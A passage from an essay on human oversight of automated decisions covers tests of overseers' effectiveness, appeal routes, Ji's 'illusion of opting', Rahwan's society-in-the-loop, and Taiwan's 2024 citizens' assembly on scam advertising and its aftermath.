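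*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that such a test could measure. An overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In a benefits office, testers could check whether a caseworker's overrides take effect or a colleague reverses them, and whether she can find the evidence that would expose a mistake. They could compare her work in the first and last hours of the day to see how much tiredness affects it. Intentions are harder to measure, but testers could look at her targets, since a caseworker whose bonus depends on cleared files has a reason to put speed ahead of correct payments.

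The test should also compare results. Suppose the office thoroughly investigates 800 old flags and finds that 200 were wrong. One team of caseworkers then reviews the flags with four minutes for each, as in the first benefits office, and a second team gets the full file and 12 minutes for each. The number of wrong flags each team catches shows how many people it would protect, compared with letting the model decide alone. The office would also need to count the correct flags each team overturned and break down all these figures by group.

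At 15 minutes per investigation, the whole exercise would take about 413 hours, or roughly three months of one caseworker's time. That is a small amount of work for a system used to judge thousands of people, but too much for a small council that wants software to sort its emails.

An organisation can also prepare for the test instead of the work. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2025), describes how Meta responded to Japanese regulators' concerns about fraudulent advertisements. Meta realised that the regulators were searching its public library of advertisements as a simple test of its efforts. Its staff found the search terms that people in Japan used most, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. In the last four days of the campaign they found none. Meta replied that it had removed the advertisements from its platforms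 as well as from the library, so users did benefit. But the searches no longer showed how much fraud remained elsewhere. An agency could give its reviewers extra time during a trial and take it away after approval, so someone outside the agency needs to repeat the test without warning.

Testing once is even less adequate for AI agents, because their tasks vary too much for anyone to try them all beforehand. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe three practices for overseeing agents: auditing after the event, monitoring in real time, and steering. They think human oversight will remain necessary, but that having a person in the loop is not enough.

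Green has strong evidence that existing oversight policies rest on untested assumptions. Whether his proposed replacement would do better is less certain, because agencies would write their own justifications and a busy legislature might approve them unread. But unlike a law that merely requires "human involvement", his proposal would at least produce figures that critics could challenge.

### The person the decision is about

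Both arrangements so far focus on the people who run or supervise a system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that researchers studying human control likewise focus on whether a judge, doctor or caseworker reasons well with AI support, and pay less attention to whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

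Ji's larger subject is the choices that shape a life. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for decisions that transform a person, can't be undone, and leave her aware of the life she did not choose. She contrasted it with drifting, in which a person commits herself to a future in small steps without noticing. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A school-leaver might receive a ranked list of careers, choose the first and feel that she has made her own decision, although she never learned what measure of success the ranking used or which careers it left out. The list may be the only guide for a school-leaver who has no well-informed parents or teachers to offer other opinions.

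The "illusion of opting" therefore affects people who use AI for advice as well as people an institution judges. It doesn't apply to every automated decision, since nobody chooses to have their payments suspended. But a claimant can be in a similar position if the office lets her choose whether to repay £1,500 in instalments or all at once without mentioning that she may not owe it.

Ji also sees a limit to the usual idea of "recourse", which is to tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. A bank might tell an applicant that it would lend to her if she earned £2,000 more a year. This is useful if she can earn more, but it assumes that the bank's target is right and that she should adapt to it.

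Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica go further in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (*Law, Technology and Humans*, 2026) and propose treating oversight itself as contestation. They criticise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act because it treats the overseer as a single, interchangeable operator who watches a screen and has a stop button. In their view, this wrongly places the human outside and above the machine and excludes the social negotiation through which people settle what a rule means. They would ask what people ought to contest together instead of what one person must supervise.

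They presented the idea as an installation at a festival in Linz in 2025. Visitors faced 34 glowing red buttons and 33 screen modules showing police and military footage, which software scanned for threats. The buttons changed the software's behaviour in ways visitors couldn't predict, there was no manual, and no button could stop the system from doing harm. The installation makes the weakness of the stop-button idea easy to grasp, but it is an artwork and doesn't specify who may contest a decision, before whom, or what happens if they win.

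### What an appeal route needs

An appeal has to start with information the person can use. The woman whose brother repays her £300 a month can't answer a letter that gives only her risk score of 87, but she can explain the repayments the same day if the office tells her that regular payments from one account look like wages. She also needs to reach someone who can restore her payments, did not make the original decision, and will look at evidence beyond the score. The office should let her appeal by telephone, help her if she struggles with forms, and keep paying her until it has decided.

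Winning may not repair the damage. After two months without income, the claimant may have borrowed at high interest or dropped out of a training course. Ji calls for "counterfactual reparation", which covers the alternatives a decision closed off. It includes durable records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, chances to revisit a decision, second chances when a path fails, and support for people who want to return to the path they lost. For the claimant, this could mean the office pays the interest on her debt and helps her return to the course.

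The main weakness of appeals is that few people make them. Cigna, the insurer whose doctors refused claims in batches, expected only 5% of people to appeal. Suppose a benefits office wrongly suspends payments to 100 people, 5% of them appeal, and four in five appeals succeed. Only four people get their money back. A hurried reviewer who catches just one mistake in five would protect 20 people, before they lost any money. For appeals to correct as many mistakes, 25 of the 100 would have to appeal. The people least likely to appeal are often those with the least time, money and confidence, and Ji thinks they are also the least able to cope with a wrong decision.

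An office can make each appeal count for more by reopening every similar case when one succeeds. Courts can do this on a larger scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued despite an official's warning, but a test case ended it and led to refunds for people who had never sued. That took about three years, however, and a court can only stop what the law forbids. Letting people contest decisions works best as an addition to an earlier check, because it brings in evidence from the one person who knows the facts, but usually only after the harm has happened.

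### Society in the loop

Reviewers and appeals apply a system's goals to particular people. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, asks who should set those goals. He thinks a human in the loop is adequate when everyone wants the same thing, as when a pilot watches an autopilot to keep passengers safe, but not when a system has broad effects on people whose interests conflict, as with software that controls millions of cars.

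In such cases, society must also settle which values matter more when they conflict, and who benefits and who loses out. A speed limit of zero, for example, would prevent every crash but make roads useless, so regulators look for a balance people can accept. Software for self-driving cars involves a similar trade-off between passengers and pedestrians, but one that is much harder to see. Rahwan sums up his proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop. People would state what they expect, engineers would turn this into measurable requirements, and auditors would check how the system behaves.

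Rahwan discusses the journalist Walter Lippmann's old objection that the public can't know enough to settle technical policy. Rahwan accepts that experts must supply the facts, but argues that they can't dictate a society's values. To find out what people value, he ran an online survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars, which had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. But such a survey records first reactions, and respondents never have to persuade anyone who disagrees.

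Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese minister, rejects Rahwan's starting point. Tang compares a human in the loop of AI to a hamster in a wheel, which gets plenty of exercise but "isn't steering". Tang would take the human out of the AI's loop and put "AI in the loop of humanity", where it helps people reach their own decisions. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Tang describes voting every few years as a very thin stream of information and suggests using AI to help governments listen to more people, more often.

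### Taiwan's citizens' assembly

Taiwan tried something like this on 23 March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. The organisers chose people from these to match the population by age, gender and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. 447 people, divided into 44 groups, took part in two online sessions. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, confirms the number of participants and lists the topics, which included whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely.

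Software managed the speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. Tang explains that AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the others at their table before an idea could go forward. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should be mainly responsible for identifying the risks of generative AI, and 85.5% wanted substantial fines for platforms that caused harm by misusing it. *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, a Japanese note that quotes the ministry's results, reports that both figures had fallen during the day, by 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points. The majorities therefore existed before the discussion and mostly held after people heard objections.

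Tang says that the government published draft laws in May and that they passed in July. The assembly was not solely responsible for them. Taiwan had already passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products, and the ministry linked the assembly's results to an anti-fraud bill the cabinet had recently proposed. In 2024 regulators extended verification to all advertisers. According to the documents that Reuters obtained, the regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

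Fraud then fell, though estimates of how much differ. The ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and impersonation ones by 94%. The technology site mashdigi reports police figures showing that fake-investment fraud cases and the money lost to them have both fallen by more than 70% since August 2024. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29% in the places that required it. These figures measure different things, and Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanner and a reporting website, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the assembly, or even to verification. Tang's claim in the AI Now interview that deepfake advertisements have disappeared is slightly overstated, since Taiwan fined Meta for four violations in 2025.

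Some of the harm also moved to other countries. Meta's documents show that its system displayed the blocked advertisements more often there. The 447 participants could represent people in Taiwan, but nobody had asked the people abroad who now saw more scams. When one society is in the loop, its decisions can burden people outside it who have no vote.

### Can the public govern single decisions?

A public process can govern individual decisions through a rule that needs no judgement to apply. A journalist writing in the Taipei Times (2025) tried to buy fraudulent advertisements as an experiment and could not aim them at Taiwan or Singapore, because both require advertisers to verify their identity. An advertiser either has proved its identity or has not, so software can enforce the public's decision on every advertisement. A benefits office could likewise follow a rule that no payment stops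 until the claimant has had 14 days to reply.

But an assembly can't determine whether £300 from a brother is a loan repayment. If 447 people each spent four hours discussing the question, they would also use nearly 1,800 hours, enough for caseworkers to make 15-minute enquiries into more than 7,000 claims. Rahwan acknowledges that society in the loop works on a slower timescale, closer to public feedback on legislation than to feedback on frequent small decisions. Someone or something still has to apply the public's rules to each case, and Tang's contrast leaves open whether that should be a machine, a person or both.

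### Which arrangement suits which decision?

Deferring to the machine suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which claimants should get a reminder to update their address. An unnecessary letter wastes a few minutes, and a person who approved every letter would soon stop reading them. The office would do better to have that person audit a random sample, counting errors separately for each group of claimants, and to give people an easy way to correct a mistake.

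Suspending benefits is also a frequent decision, but a month without income can do lasting damage. The office can let software do whatever is easy to reverse, such as continuing a payment or asking for a document, and require a person with separate evidence to approve any suspension. Green's test would show whether that person has enough time to make a difference, and claimants would lose much less if they could appeal before the suspension rather than afterwards.

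The case for deferring to the machine is weakest when decisions are rare and irreversible, such as whether to bomb a building. An appeal comes too late, and there are too few cases to show that the machine is reliable. A machine that is wrong a quarter of the time would still get ten decisions in a row right about 6% of the time. These decisions need a person who can refuse beforehand, has time to consult a separate source, and works in an institution that has tested her with realistic exercises. If the exercises show that she can't catch the errors that matter, the institution should not use the system for that purpose, even if the machine is accurate on average.

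None of this settles a dispute over goals, such as whether regular gifts from relatives should count as income. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics alone can't resolve such disputes, because the options serve different values that have no common measure. They want developers to give people ways to dissent, and to treat dissent as a sign that the system's specification may need to change. A parliament or a citizens' assembly is better placed to settle such disputes than a caseworker. But random selection alone may give the people most affected little say. If one person in twenty claims the benefit, an assembly of 447 would include about 22 claimants. The organisers could recruit more claimants, as Taiwan's organisers did with digital professionals.
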